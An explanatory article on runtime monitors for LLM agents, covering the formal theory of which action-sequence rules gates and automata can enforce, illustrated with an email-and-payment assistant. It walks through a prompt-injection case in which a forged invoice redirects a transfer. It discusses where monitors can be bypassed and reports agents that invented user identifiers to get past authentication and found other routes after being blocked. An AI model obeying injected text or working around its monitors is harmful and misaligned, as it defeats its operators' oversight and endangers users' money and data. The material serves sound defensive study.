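# Runtime enforcement of action sequences in LLM agents: what safety shields and Simplex monitors guarantee, and what they cannot express

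## Agents, tool calls and the monitor between them

Runtime enforcement means watching a program while it runs and stepping in before it breaks a rule. The idea goes back to the early 1970s, when people worried that users of a shared computer would get into one another's files. Its newest application is the LLM agent, a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses the next action and ordinary software carries it out. Agents send email, edit files and move money, so some of their mistakes are irreversible.

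Testing an agent only measures how often it misbehaves. For certain rules, a monitor between the agent and its tools can guarantee that no run will break the rule, whatever the model proposes. Theorists have worked out quite precisely which rules can be enforced this way and under what assumptions. There are fewer such rules than one might hope, and the guarantee depends heavily on the assumptions.

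### The agent loop and its trace

An agent runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, often called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. The model then generates either an answer to the user, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

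The model acts on the world only by writing requests, which the harness carries out. In Codex, each request is a structured record containing the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier, and the output comes back in a second record with the same identifier. The call has no effect until the harness runs it. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the developer documentation for its Claude agents, describes the same cycle, along with "hooks" that developers can attach to intercept, modify or block a call before it runs.

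An agent's trace is the ordered record of its tool calls, with their arguments and results. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) also includes the messages between user and assistant. The paper's monitors read only this trace and do not observe or constrain the model's reasoning before a call.

The trace differs from the prompt, which also contains past calls and results but may be shortened. When a conversation outgrows a set length, for example, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. A monitor that needs to know whether the user approved a payment three hundred calls ago must therefore keep its own log. The order of the log also matters. Anthropic's software helps here because it runs tools that change something one after another, though it may run several read-only tools at once.

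*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) formalizes this. An action is a tool name with data values, and a trace is a finite or infinite sequence of actions. Amounts, addresses and message texts can take infinitely many values, so even an agent with five tools has infinitely many possible actions, and nobody can list all the permitted ones. A policy, the rule that a monitor enforces, therefore has to be a condition on the data and the history. Formally, it is usually the set of traces the rule allows.

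### Prompt injection and harm by ordinary steps

The model receives everything as text, including the user's request, web pages and emails, so anyone who can get text in front of it can try to give it orders. Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an agent will read, to steer its later actions. Fortune (2025) gives the example of a web page containing commands, invisible to human visitors, that tell an agent to share its user's emails or drain a bank account. The same article quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

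Models have since become much harder to fool. The Decoder reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, which show no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, against 5.5% for the previous model. Indirect attacks remain harder to stop. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks made directly through chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in content that an agent processes. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark whose models include old and small ones such as GPT-4o-mini, reports a much higher average success rate, 19.6% of attack runs. These tests use different attacks, so their results are not directly comparable, but most of the rates are above zero. Because an email costs nothing to send, an attacker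 who writes to ten thousand assistants can accept a success rate of 2%.

This example shows what a successful attack looks like from outside. An assistant, similar to one Ray uses as an example, handles a user's email and payments. It has tools to read mail, look up a contact, send an email, transfer money and issue a receipt. It also has the user's calendar in its context so that it can answer meeting requests. A plumber's invoice arrives for 480 euros, but a forger has added a line in white type saying that the plumber has changed banks and giving a new account number. The assistant reads the mail, looks up the plumber, transfers 480 euros to the new account and emails the plumber to say that the money is on its way.

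The agent makes every one of these calls on ordinary days. A filter that inspects only the transfer finds a reasonable amount and purpose, but misses that the account number came from a stranger's text two calls earlier in the trace. Kekatos and colleagues make the general point that a payment can be dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion because nobody approved it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes the same pattern without any attacker. A model's plan can read fluently and still access data before authenticating, or combine steps that are each plausible but jointly catastrophic.

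Injection is therefore only one of several causes of forbidden calls. A monitor checks the calls themselves, so it does not need to identify the cause or the model's motives. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorisation rules for agents, is designed to block a forbidden call even when the agent proposes it deliberately.

### A monitor at the call boundary

A monitor, in the broad sense, is any component that watches a run step by step and may intervene. A gate is a monitor that allows, blocks or replaces each tool call before it takes effect.

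*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a monitor as a triple $(\mu_0, \mathit{mdecide}, \mathit{mnext})$. The starting state $\mu_0$ is the monitor's memory before anything has happened. The function $\mathit{mdecide}$ takes the current state, a tool and its arguments, and returns a response and a new state. The function $\mathit{mnext}$ updates the state after each step of the agent. In one worked example, the state is the set of tools the agent may still use. Trusted inputs can add tools to the set, and reading from an untrusted source removes certain tools. Applied to the email assistant, such a monitor could withdraw the transfer tool as soon as the assistant opens a message from outside. The assistant would then be unable to pay the forged invoice or a real one unless the user restored the tool.

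The run continues after the gate blocks a call. According to Anthropic, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Each refusal can therefore affect which calls the model proposes next.

### Three conditions on the monitor itself

People must be able to trust the monitor, whatever rules it applies. The standard account of what this requires is Anderson's (1972) *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to run their own programs on one machine. The study describes a "reference monitor" that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do, and it sets three conditions that the monitor must meet.

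The monitor must be tamper-proof, because otherwise the program it checks could alter it. It must always run. If designers suspend it for some programs, Anderson argued, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to examine. The monitor must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) gives the strictest version of this last condition, that it must be possible to prove the mechanism correct.

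A Honeywell computer of the time did not meet all the conditions, whether the monitor is taken to be its hardware or its operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call on the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the hardware check did not always run. If GCOS III is treated as the monitor instead, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to examine, and testers had already broken into it several times.

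The US federal catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, still specifies these conditions in almost Anderson's words. Builders of agent monitors also cite them but meet them unevenly.

*Causality Laundering* (2026) presents a monitor called ARM that arguably meets all three requirements. ARM is the only route between the model and the server that hosts its tools. It runs in a separate process, where the agent cannot edit the rules. Each call passes through four deterministic layers, any of which can refuse it. However, whether calls can bypass ARM depends on how the operator deploys it, and real deployments have routes around their monitors. Codex, for example, restricts file and network access for commands run by its own shell tool, but not for tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for plugging tools into models. Those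 tools have to supply their own guardrails, which is the same problem GCOS III had fifty years ago.

*Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor at the call boundary can also miss actions because it sees only those an agent declares. If the declared action is "run this script", the monitor can tell little about what will happen. *Tether* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier agent monitors for assuming structured calls with a known meaning. The email assistant's five tools fit that assumption, so it is a simpler case than an agent with a command line, whose real effects may not match the events a monitor records.

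Agenra does about as well as any system on size. By default, a small core makes its decisions, and the core's functions have proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, though the compiler and runtime underneath must still be trusted. The monitor in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) is weaker, which the paper admits more openly than most. It is only partly tamper-proof, and the part that people can verify is a pattern matcher that an adversary can bypass. The weakest arrangement on this condition is a second language model that reviews each command before it runs, which Tether reports in many production harnesses. The second model may catch a great deal, but no one can test it completely or prove it correct, so it fails Anderson's third condition outright.

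Even a perfect monitor can enforce only the rules people have written, and it relies on the information they give it. With Agenra, the application's developers must correctly describe what each tool does, which sources to trust and how users issue approvals. If an intruder has altered the contact directory, a correct monitor will follow its rule, look up the plumber and let the money go to the thief.

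### Soundness, transparency and six policies

A monitor is sound if no trace it lets through violates the policy, and transparent if it leaves compliant traces unchanged. Either property is easy to get alone. A gate that blocks every call to the email assistant's tools is sound because it never lets a bad transfer through, and a gate that allows every call is transparent because it changes nothing. Ray calls a monitor effective if it is both sound and transparent, which is harder to achieve.

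Ray defines both soundness and transparency strictly. Soundness must hold for every possible stream of proposals, including one an attacker dictates and one the model produces by retrying after each refusal. Transparency must hold at every step, so a gate that delays a legitimate payment violates it, even if the plumber is paid by evening.

How much of this a monitor can achieve depends on the policy. Here are six for the email assistant.

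- (A) The assistant makes no transfer unless the user has already approved that payee and that amount. Approval of 480 euros for the plumber's account covers neither 4,800 euros to the same account nor 480 euros to another.
- (B) Transfers to any one payee stay under a daily cap, say 1,000 euros, by a clock that the assistant cannot set. Three payments of 400 euros on one day break the rule, though any two of them would not.
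- (C) After the user revokes access, the assistant sends nothing, neither email nor money.
- (D) No personal data goes to a recipient who is not on the user's approved list.
- (E) Every transfer is eventually followed by a receipt. The rule sets no deadline. A receipt goes into the user's own records, so issuing one does not count as sending something under C.
- (F) What the assistant discloses about the calendar must not depend on the private reasons for busy slots. A colleague who asks about Tuesday at three may learn that the user is busy. The reply must be the same whether the slot holds a job interview or a haircut.

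Rule A is a stricter version of one that Kekatos and colleagues tested on recorded runs, which requires some earlier approval for a payment. Rules B, C and D follow the three that Ray sets for a similar assistant. Rule E is close to another of Ray's examples, in which a confirmation must eventually follow every payment.

The transfer for the forged invoice violates A if the user had approved the plumber's old account and the monitor compares account numbers. If the approval screen showed only the plumber's name, the monitor would find a matching approval and allow the transfer. The transfer complies with B, because 480 euros is under the cap, and with C. It also complies with E if a receipt eventually arrives.

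A human bookkeeper could treat all six as the same kind of instruction, but a monitor needs different mechanisms to enforce them, and the wording gives little hint of which are hard. The first distinction in the theory is whether a violation, once it has happened, always shows in the calls made so far.

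## Safety properties and the limit on monitors that can only stop a run

When the assistant transfers money that nobody approved, the record up to that call already shows that it violated rule A, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. If it has transferred money but not yet issued a receipt, the record can't show that it violated rule E, because it may still issue the receipt, even a year later.

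Leslie Lamport described safety and liveness properties in 1977. A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) turned these informal descriptions into the definitions researchers still use.

### The two definitions

Let $\Sigma$ be the set of possible actions, $\Sigma^*$ the set of finite traces and $\Sigma^\omega$ the set of infinite ones. A property $P$ is a set of infinite traces, namely those that comply with the rule. (A run that ends becomes infinite by repeating its last state forever.) If $\sigma[..i]$ stands for the first $i$ actions of $\sigma$, then $P$ is a safety property when

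$$\forall \sigma \in \Sigma^\omega:\ \sigma \notin P \Rightarrow \exists i \ge 0\ \ \forall \beta \in \Sigma^\omega:\ \sigma[..i]\,\beta \notin P.$$

In words, every violating trace reaches a point after which no continuation can make it compliant. The trace up to that point is a bad prefix. $P$ is a liveness property when

$$\forall \alpha \in \Sigma^*\ \ \exists \beta \in \Sigma^\omega:\ \alpha\beta \in P,$$

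so that every finite trace, whatever it contains, has some compliant continuation. The continuation may depend on how the trace began. After three transfers without receipts, for example, it has to include three receipts.

Rules A, B and C are safety properties. So is D, provided there is a reliable way to tell whether a text contains personal data. E is a liveness property. F is neither, because it compares runs and so is not a set of traces. The only property that is both safety and liveness is the set of all traces, which forbids nothing.

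Alpern and Schneider also describe safety properties geometrically, counting two traces as close if they share a long prefix. Safety properties are then exactly the closed sets, which contain the limit of every convergent sequence of their members. E is not closed. In trace $t_n$, the assistant transfers money, makes $n$ harmless calls and then issues the receipt. Every $t_n$ complies with E, but as $n$ grows, the traces converge to one that violates E because the receipt never arrives. Traces that comply with A cannot converge to one that violates it. If the limit had an unapproved transfer as its seventh call, every trace close enough to it would begin with the same seven calls and would violate A too.

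Liveness properties are the dense sets, meaning those with members arbitrarily close to every trace. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) writes this as $\mathrm{Prefixes}(P) = \Sigma^*$, which means that every finite trace can be extended to one that satisfies $P$. A monitor that has received only a finite trace can therefore never detect that a run has violated a liveness property.

### Splitting a mixed rule

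Many natural rules combine safety and liveness. The rule "every transfer is preceded by an approval and eventually followed by a receipt" is not a liveness property, because no continuation can repair an unapproved transfer. It is not a safety property either, because a run that lacks only a receipt has no bad prefix. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

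To prove this, let $\bar{P}$ be the smallest safety property that contains $P$, which consists of the traces whose every prefix has some continuation in $P$. Let $L$ be the set of all traces except those in $\bar{P}$ but not in $P$. Then $\bar{P} \cap L = P$. To see that $L$ is a liveness property, suppose that some finite trace $\alpha$ had no continuation in $L$. All its continuations would then lie in $\bar{P}$ but outside $P$. Since none of them is in $P$, $\alpha$ is a bad prefix for $P$, so $\bar{P}$ cannot contain any trace that begins with $\alpha$, which is a contradiction.

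For the mixed rule, $\bar{P}$ is the set of traces in which an approval precedes every transfer, because the assistant can always continue such a trace by issuing any outstanding receipts. $L$ contains the traces in which either some transfer lacks prior approval or every transfer gets its receipt. When every transfer has prior approval, $L$ and E impose the same requirement.

Separating safety from liveness is useful because they need different proof methods. To prove a safety property of an ordinary program, you show that every step preserves some condition. To prove a liveness property, you typically find a quantity that keeps shrinking until the required event happens. It is hard to see what that quantity would be for a language model that may propose anything next. A gate can enforce the approval requirement, but something else has to ensure that the receipts are produced.

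### Why stopping a run enforces only safety

Fifteen years later, Schneider asked in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only terminate a program that is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work roughly this way. Such a monitor receives the steps of one run as they happen, with no information about later steps or what the program would have done in other runs.

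Schneider first defined a policy broadly, as any yes-or-no condition on the set of a program's possible runs, so that the answer would not be circular. Because the monitor receives only one run, it has to apply some test $\hat{P}$ to each run separately, and the program satisfies the policy if all its runs pass. This requirement narrows the class of policies and already excludes F.

The monitor also cannot give a run credit for what it might do later. Suppose that $\hat{P}$ rejects a finite trace $\tau$ but accepts a longer trace that begins with $\tau$. The run might end at $\tau$, so the monitor has to prevent $\tau$, and in doing so it prevents the acceptable longer trace as well. An enforceable test must therefore reject every continuation of a finite trace that it rejects:

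$$\neg \hat{P}(\tau) \Rightarrow \forall \sigma:\ \neg \hat{P}(\tau\sigma).$$

Finally, the monitor has to act at some definite moment, so if $\hat{P}$ rejects an infinite run, it must already reject some finite beginning of it:

$$\neg \hat{P}(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i:\ \neg \hat{P}(\sigma[..i]).$$

Together these conditions mean that every violation has a bad prefix, which is the definition of a safety property. No monitor of this kind can enforce a policy that is not a safety property.

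Rule E has this problem because no receipt exists just after a transfer. If the monitor treats that trace as a violation, it has to stop every transfer, including those that a receipt would have followed. If it allows the transfer, the assistant may never issue the receipt, and the monitor will have no grounds to act at any later point. Ray proves the same for gates on LLM agents, using a rule much like E.

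Gates on LLM agents usually refuse a call and let the run continue, whereas Schneider's monitor ends the run. Schneider notes that letting the monitor notify the program instead of terminating it does not enlarge the class of enforceable policies. Ray models a refused call as a step with no external effect, and finds that a gate can be both sound and transparent exactly when the policy is a safety property and an algorithm can recognise its good prefixes. Edit automata, which are monitors that can hold actions back and release them later, can enforce more policies.

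A monitor still enforces a safety property if it forbids additional traces, though it may then stop some compliant runs. If one monitor enforces property A and another enforces property C, running them together enforces both.

### A security automaton for rules A and C

Schneider describes these monitors as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, possibly infinite, and reads one event at a time. If it has a transition for the event, the monitor lets the event happen and the automaton moves to its next state. If it has no transition, the monitor stops the run.

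Rule C needs only two states, before and after the user revokes access. Rule A also needs a memory, the set $S$ of pairs $(p, a)$ for which the user has approved a transfer of amount $a$ to account $p$. The automaton for both rules starts in the active state with $S$ empty.

| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Active | User approves amount $a$ for account $p$ | Active, with $(p, a)$ added to $S$ |
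| Active | Transfer of $a$ to $p$, with $(p, a)$ in $S$ | Active |
| Active | Transfer of $a$ to $p$, with $(p, a)$ not in $S$ | None (violates A) |
| Active | Email | Active |
| Active | User revokes access | Revoked |
| Revoked | Transfer or email | None (violates C) |
| Either | Anything else | Unchanged |

Suppose the user has approved a payment of 480 euros to the plumber's usual account, K, and a forged invoice names a new account, N. Here is the automaton on an honest run and on one the forger has steered.

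| Step | Compliant trace | State afterwards | Violating trace | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User approves 480 for K | Active, $S = \{(K, 480)\}$ | User approves 480 for K | Active, $S = \{(K, 480)\}$ |
| 2 | Read invoice | Unchanged | Read forged invoice | Unchanged |
| 3 | Transfer 480 to K | Unchanged | Transfer 480 to N | No transition |
| 4 | Issue receipt | Unchanged | | |
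| 5 | User revokes access | Revoked | | |
| 6 | Read mail | Revoked | | |

Schneider's monitor would end the violating run at step 3. A gate would instead refuse the transfer and leave the state unchanged, so the assistant could still pay the plumber at K.

Approvals and revocations come from the user, and the monitor cannot refuse them, so the automaton needs a transition for both in every state. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) calls such events observable but not controllable. The assistant must not be able to fake these events, or it could approve its own transfers. Schneider likewise assumes that the monitor's input matches what the program does and that the program cannot write to the monitor's state.

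$S$ may grow without limit, but Schneider argues that the policies people care about need only modest memory. Ray's analysis of spending caps supports this. For rule B, a gate keeps one running total per payee and day. Totals never fall, so every total above the cap has the same consequences, and with a cap of 1,000 euros the gate never has to store a number above 1,001. The number of comparisons needed to find a total grows only with the logarithm of the number of stored entries.

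### Bad prefixes that no algorithm can find

By Schneider's theorem, every policy that a stopping monitor can enforce is a safety property. Some safety properties, however, cannot be enforced by any monitor, because enforcement requires an algorithm that can decide whether any given finite trace is acceptable. Schneider's original paper left this condition implicit, Viswanathan added it in 2000, and Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider discuss it in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006).

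Suppose the email assistant can also run scripts, but must never start one that would eventually contact an outside server. This rule is a safety property, since the call that starts such a script completes a bad prefix. But no algorithm can decide for every script whether it will ever contact an outside server, because such an algorithm would also solve Turing's halting problem. A gate that has to decide before the script starts will therefore misjudge some scripts or never reach a decision.

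Rewording the rule can remove the need for foresight. If the rule says that no script may contact an outside server, a monitor that follows the script's own steps can stop it when it is about to connect. Hamlen and colleagues make the same point with a program that must not write to the boot sector of a disk. No analysis in advance can determine for all programs whether they will do so, but a monitor can easily enforce the rule.

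A monitor can wait for a violation only if it can still prevent the harm then. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a service that lends a resource to untrusted programs and cannot take it back. When a program declares that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another. The rule forbids a program from declaring this if it might use the resource again. A monitor that waits for the later use will detect it, but by then two programs may be sharing the resource. To act in time, the monitor would have to predict what the program will do, which is again the halting problem.

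The monitor's own response can also violate the policy. Suppose a program must perform some action, such as closing a bank session, before it terminates. A monitor that can only terminate programs cannot enforce this policy, because terminating a program with an open session violates it. Hamlen and colleagues therefore require the whole monitored run, including the monitor's interventions, to satisfy the policy.

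Computability also limits what policy writers can check. Ray proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a draft policy ever blocks anything if the policy language has two counters that policies can increase, decrease and test for zero. A gate could still enforce each such policy call by call. The check is possible for a more restricted language that covers spending caps, rate limits and revocation, though it may take a lot of computation. Basin and colleagues study whether a monitor can enforce a given policy at all. An algorithm can decide this for policies that a machine with fixed, finite memory can recognise, but not for the broader class that context-free grammars describe.

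### Deadlines and runs cut short

A deadline might make Rule E easier to enforce. Suppose a receipt must follow each transfer within ten steps, where a step is any event in the trace. This is a safety property, and a bad prefix is one in which ten steps follow a transfer and none of them is its receipt. On Schneider's account, a monitor can enforce it. If nine steps pass without the receipt and the tenth would not be the receipt either, the monitor stops the run before the tenth step happens.

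The monitor prevents every bad prefix, but the user still has no receipt. Whether the monitor has enforced anything useful depends on how one judges a run it stopped early.

*Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths* (Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, 2003) sets out three ways to judge a run that is cut short. The problem arose in hardware testing, where a simulation may stop before the circuit has finished its work. On the weak view, a truncated run passes unless something has already gone wrong. On the strong view, it passes only if it already shows that the full run would comply. On the neutral view, the point where the run was cut short counts as its real end, so it passes only if everything required has happened by then and nothing forbidden has.

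A halted run with an outstanding receipt passes on the weak view and fails on the strong and neutral views. The strong view is useless for rule A, because a finite run can never prove that the assistant would not make an unapproved transfer later, so every halted run would fail. The neutral view seems closest to what the user wants, since it checks the approvals so far and also requires the receipt. But on that view, a monitor cannot enforce the deadline by halting the run when the deadline arrives, because the receipt is still outstanding.

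*More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) considers a program that must release a resource within ten steps of acquiring it. The paper counts a run that ends after eight steps without a release as a violation. But those eight steps are not a bad prefix, because the run could have continued and released the resource at the ninth step. The paper concludes that the rule is not purely a safety property and that a monitor that can only stop runs cannot enforce it. Schneider classifies a very similar rule as an enforceable safety property. The two classifications differ only because they count unfinished runs differently. The convention of repeating the last state forever gives a third result. If the repeats count as steps, the deadline passes even after the program has stopped, so the rule is a safety property that halting cannot enforce.

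Real-time deadlines pose the same difficulty under any convention, because a monitor can halt a program but not a clock. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that a promise to respond within a certain time has many characteristics of safety, because time always moves on. Basin and colleagues show why this does not make it enforceable. They compare two rules that are both safety properties in the ordinary sense. One forbids any login for three time units after a failure, and a monitor enforces it by refusing logins until that time has passed. The other requires a delivery within three time units of each request. If three ticks of the clock pass after a request without a delivery, the run is still compliant, so the monitor must let it continue. The monitor then cannot prevent the fourth tick, which violates the rule.

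Basin and colleagues therefore adjust the definition of safety so that every violation must have a bad prefix ending in an event that the monitor can control. Rule B meets this condition even though it depends on a clock, because the event that breaks the cap is always a transfer. The rule "a receipt within an hour" does not meet it. A designer who wants receipts could instead forbid any new transfer while an earlier one lacks its receipt. A gate can enforce that rule exactly, although the last receipt may never come.

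### Idle agents and badly chosen rules

An assistant that never calls a tool complies with rules A to E. It makes no transfers, so it owes no receipts. Schneider's example from electronic commerce has the same weakness. Once a customer has paid, the only action the automaton allows the seller is to provide the service, but the seller may also stop without providing it. Dantas and colleagues report a related gap in current agents, where most systems check the safety of individual actions and none reliably does this for whole tasks at scale.

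A gate also offers no protection against a badly chosen rule. Schneider gives the example of a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton needs just two states, but it enforces what was intended only if its "send" event covers every way of sending a message, and some of these may be deep inside the system. Language models are good at finding the ways that a rule's author forgot. Dantas and colleagues describe agents that invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks and found other unsafe routes after a monitor had blocked the direct one.

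Rule A also has a gap, because the automaton above never removes an approval from $S$. Once the user has approved 480 euros for the plumber, the assistant may pay the bill twice, and Rule B does not prevent this because the total of 960 euros is still under the daily cap. Removing each approval from $S$ after a transfer uses it would fix this, but someone has to notice the problem first.

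## Monitors that delay or replace actions, and why irreversible calls limit them

A monitor that can only stop the email assistant cannot enforce rule E, under which a receipt must follow every transfer. A more powerful monitor might hold each transfer until the receipt arrives, or issue a missing receipt itself. Such monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Most of this added power comes from delaying actions, but an agent's calls are often hard to delay because the agent needs their results before it can continue.

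### Suppression and insertion

Bauer and colleagues describe a monitor as a machine that reads the actions a program attempts and outputs the actions that take effect. Schneider's monitor copies its input until it stops the run, so later researchers call it a truncation automaton. A suppression automaton can also drop an action and let the program continue. An insertion automaton can add actions of its own, and an edit automaton can both drop and add.

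Bauer and colleagues prove that, under the strictest conditions, monitors that can delay, drop or add actions still enforce only safety properties. The first condition is that the program may attempt any sequence of actions and end at any point, which fairly describes an agent that an attacker may be steering. The second is that the monitor must pass on every action of a compliant run as it arrives. Passing on a transfer before its receipt exists is as risky as it was for Schneider's monitor, but dropping the transfer or adding another action alters a compliant run if the receipt was the very next action.

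The monitor can do more when it has advance information about the program. If every run ends with a stop event, an insertion automaton can let the transfer through, wait, and issue the missing receipt when the stop event arrives. Bauer and colleagues suggest adding such an event to ordinary programs, with a timeout for those that never finish. An agent's harness already has a suitable signal, because the loop ends when the model answers the user instead of requesting a tool. A monitor with access to the receipt tool could issue any missing receipts at that point. It could not supply a missing signature, because it lacks the signer's private key.

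Suppression lets a monitor drop one action and still allow later ones. In Bauer and colleagues' example, every program acquires a resource, uses it at most twice and releases it, but the operator then discovers that the system can support only one use per program. A truncation automaton that stopped a program before its second use would leave the resource unreleased. A suppression automaton drops the second use and lets the release through. An insertion automaton could also enforce the new limit, by issuing the release itself and then stopping the program. The same method works in general, so by this strict standard edit automata can enforce exactly what insertion automata can, although suppression often alters the run much less.

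### Holding a transfer until its receipt arrives

Three years later, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, dropped the requirement that the monitor keep pace with the program. When the program's run is compliant, the monitor's complete output must still equal it, but the actions may come out late. The edit automaton now has the transition function

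$$\delta: Q \times \Sigma \to Q \times (\Sigma \cup \{\cdot\}),$$

where $Q$ is its set of states. Given its state and the action that the program is attempting, the automaton either outputs some action and leaves the attempted one waiting, or removes the attempted action and outputs nothing (the dot). To pass an action on, it outputs that action and then removes it from the input. To halt the program, it removes everything that follows.

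The automaton can output a removed action later, so it can accept a series of requests without carrying them out, then release them together once they form a compliant trace. Databases handle transactions similarly, recording the intended changes and applying them only when the transaction is complete.

In a looser version of rule E, one receipt covers all the transfers before it. The example below shows how the buffering monitor handles it.

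| The assistant requests | The monitor holds | The monitor releases |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer 480 to K | Transfer | Nothing |
| Look up a contact | Transfer, look-up | Nothing |
| Issue receipt | Nothing | Transfer, look-up, receipt |
| Transfer 200 to M | Transfer | Nothing |

If no receipt follows the payment to M, that payment stays in the buffer and the rule still holds. If a receipt follows, the output is the same as the input.

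Ligatti and colleagues call the rules that suit this method renewal properties. Finite traces now count as members of $P$ too, and a run that ends with a receipt outstanding is not a member. $P$ is a renewal property when, for every infinite trace $\sigma$,

$$\sigma \in P \iff \{\, i : \sigma[..i] \in P \,\}\ \text{is infinite}.$$

An infinite run that complies with the rule therefore keeps reaching points where it could end without violating the rule, while an infinite run that violates it eventually reaches no more such points. The looser rule E fits this definition because a compliant run keeps reaching points where no receipt is outstanding.

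Ligatti and colleagues prove that an edit automaton can enforce every renewal property that the empty trace satisfies and that an algorithm can check on finite traces. On a compliant run, the monitor empties its buffer whenever the run so far complies. The run always reaches another such point, so every action is eventually output. On a violating run, the monitor outputs the longest compliant beginning and holds the rest forever. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. Edit automata can enforce a non-renewal property only when a single compliant continuation remains and the monitor can compute and output it.

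Rule E in its original form, with one receipt per transfer, is not a renewal property. Suppose the assistant makes transfers 1 and 2, issues receipt 1, makes transfer 3, issues receipt 2, and continues this way forever. Every transfer gets its receipt, but at least one receipt is always outstanding, so the buffer never empties and no money moves. Ligatti and colleagues give the same pattern for programs that open and close several resources. A monitor could release each transfer together with its own receipt, but this would reorder the actions. That is acceptable only under a weaker form of transparency, also defined by Ligatti and colleagues, in which the output must be equivalent to the input but need not be identical.

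### Calls whose results the agent needs

Buffering works only if an action can wait and the program can go on without its result. In the table, the assistant needs the result of the look-up. The look-up changes nothing and breaks no rule, but the monitor has to hold it behind the transfer to preserve the order, so the assistant does not get the address.

Delaying the transfer may cause a deadlock. Suppose the receipt must contain a reference number that the bank issues only after the transfer. The assistant cannot write the receipt without the number, and the monitor will not release the transfer without the receipt.

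Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, check what the program does with it and then decide whether to actually send the email. It also cannot safely delay an action whose effect depends on when it happens. Basin and colleagues remark more broadly that it remains unclear how an edit automaton would interact with a real system.

*Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) starts from the observation that in many real systems an action must return a result before the program can continue. Reddy and Jay Ligatti developed this idea into mandatory-results automata. They point out that the edit-automaton model does not include results, so it cannot represent even a program that reads an input and then prints it.

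If $A$ is the set of actions and $R$ the set of results, a mandatory-results automaton has the transition function

$$\delta: Q \times (A \cup R) \to Q \times (A \cup R).$$

The automaton receives either an action that the program requests or a result that the system returns. It must respond with one event, either an action for the system to carry out or a result for the program. For example, when a program asks to shut the machine down, the automaton can first open a confirmation window. If the user clicks OK, it sends the shutdown request to the system, and if the user cancels, it returns an empty result to the program. It can also edit results, for instance by removing hidden files from a directory listing before the program receives it.

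Most agent loops work this way because the harness adds the last result to the prompt before the model chooses its next call. A mandatory-results monitor for the email assistant could pass a transfer to the bank, receive the reference number, issue the receipt itself and only then return the number to the assistant. The monitor can guarantee that it will issue the receipt as its next action after receiving the number, but not that every transfer will have a receipt, because the bank may carry out the transfer and never reply.

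Ligatti's condition for precise enforcement lets a trace briefly violate the policy after an event reaches the monitor, provided that the monitor's one immediate response repairs the violation. This allows the monitor to enforce more than safety properties, and according to Reddy's thesis, the enforceable policies include some nontrivial liveness policies. But unlike an edit automaton, the monitor cannot collect the program's later requests before deciding on the current one. Ligatti and Reddy therefore place this kind of monitor between truncation automata and edit automata, and write that "arbitrary postponement is normally unrealistic".

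A monitor can still return a placeholder such as "transfer queued", which lets the assistant continue, but the assistant then plans its next calls around a payment that may never happen. Running commands in a disposable copy of the machine lets the monitor delay some actions again, but this doesn't work for outside systems that can't be copied, such as a bank.

### Events that a monitor can only observe

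Monitors cannot prevent or delay every event. For example, they can observe clock ticks and the email user's approvals and revocations, but cannot stop them. Most monitors also cannot control an administrator's changes to users' permissions.

Basin and colleagues allow for this by requiring every violation to have a bad prefix that ends in an event the monitor can control. To state this formally, let $U$ be the set of traces that can occur, for example those in which time never stops, and let $O$ be the set of events that the monitor can only observe. A policy $P$ then has to satisfy

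$$\forall \sigma \in U:\ \sigma \notin P \Rightarrow \exists i:\ \sigma[..i]\ \text{does not end in}\ O\ \wedge\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin P \cap U.$$

Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce $P$ exactly when this condition holds, the empty trace complies, and an algorithm can decide whether a finite trace still has a compliant continuation. Schneider had shown only that $P$ must be a safety property. Basin and colleagues' monitor stops the system, but they note that it could instead answer each request with "permit" or "deny" and let the system try something else, as a gate does.

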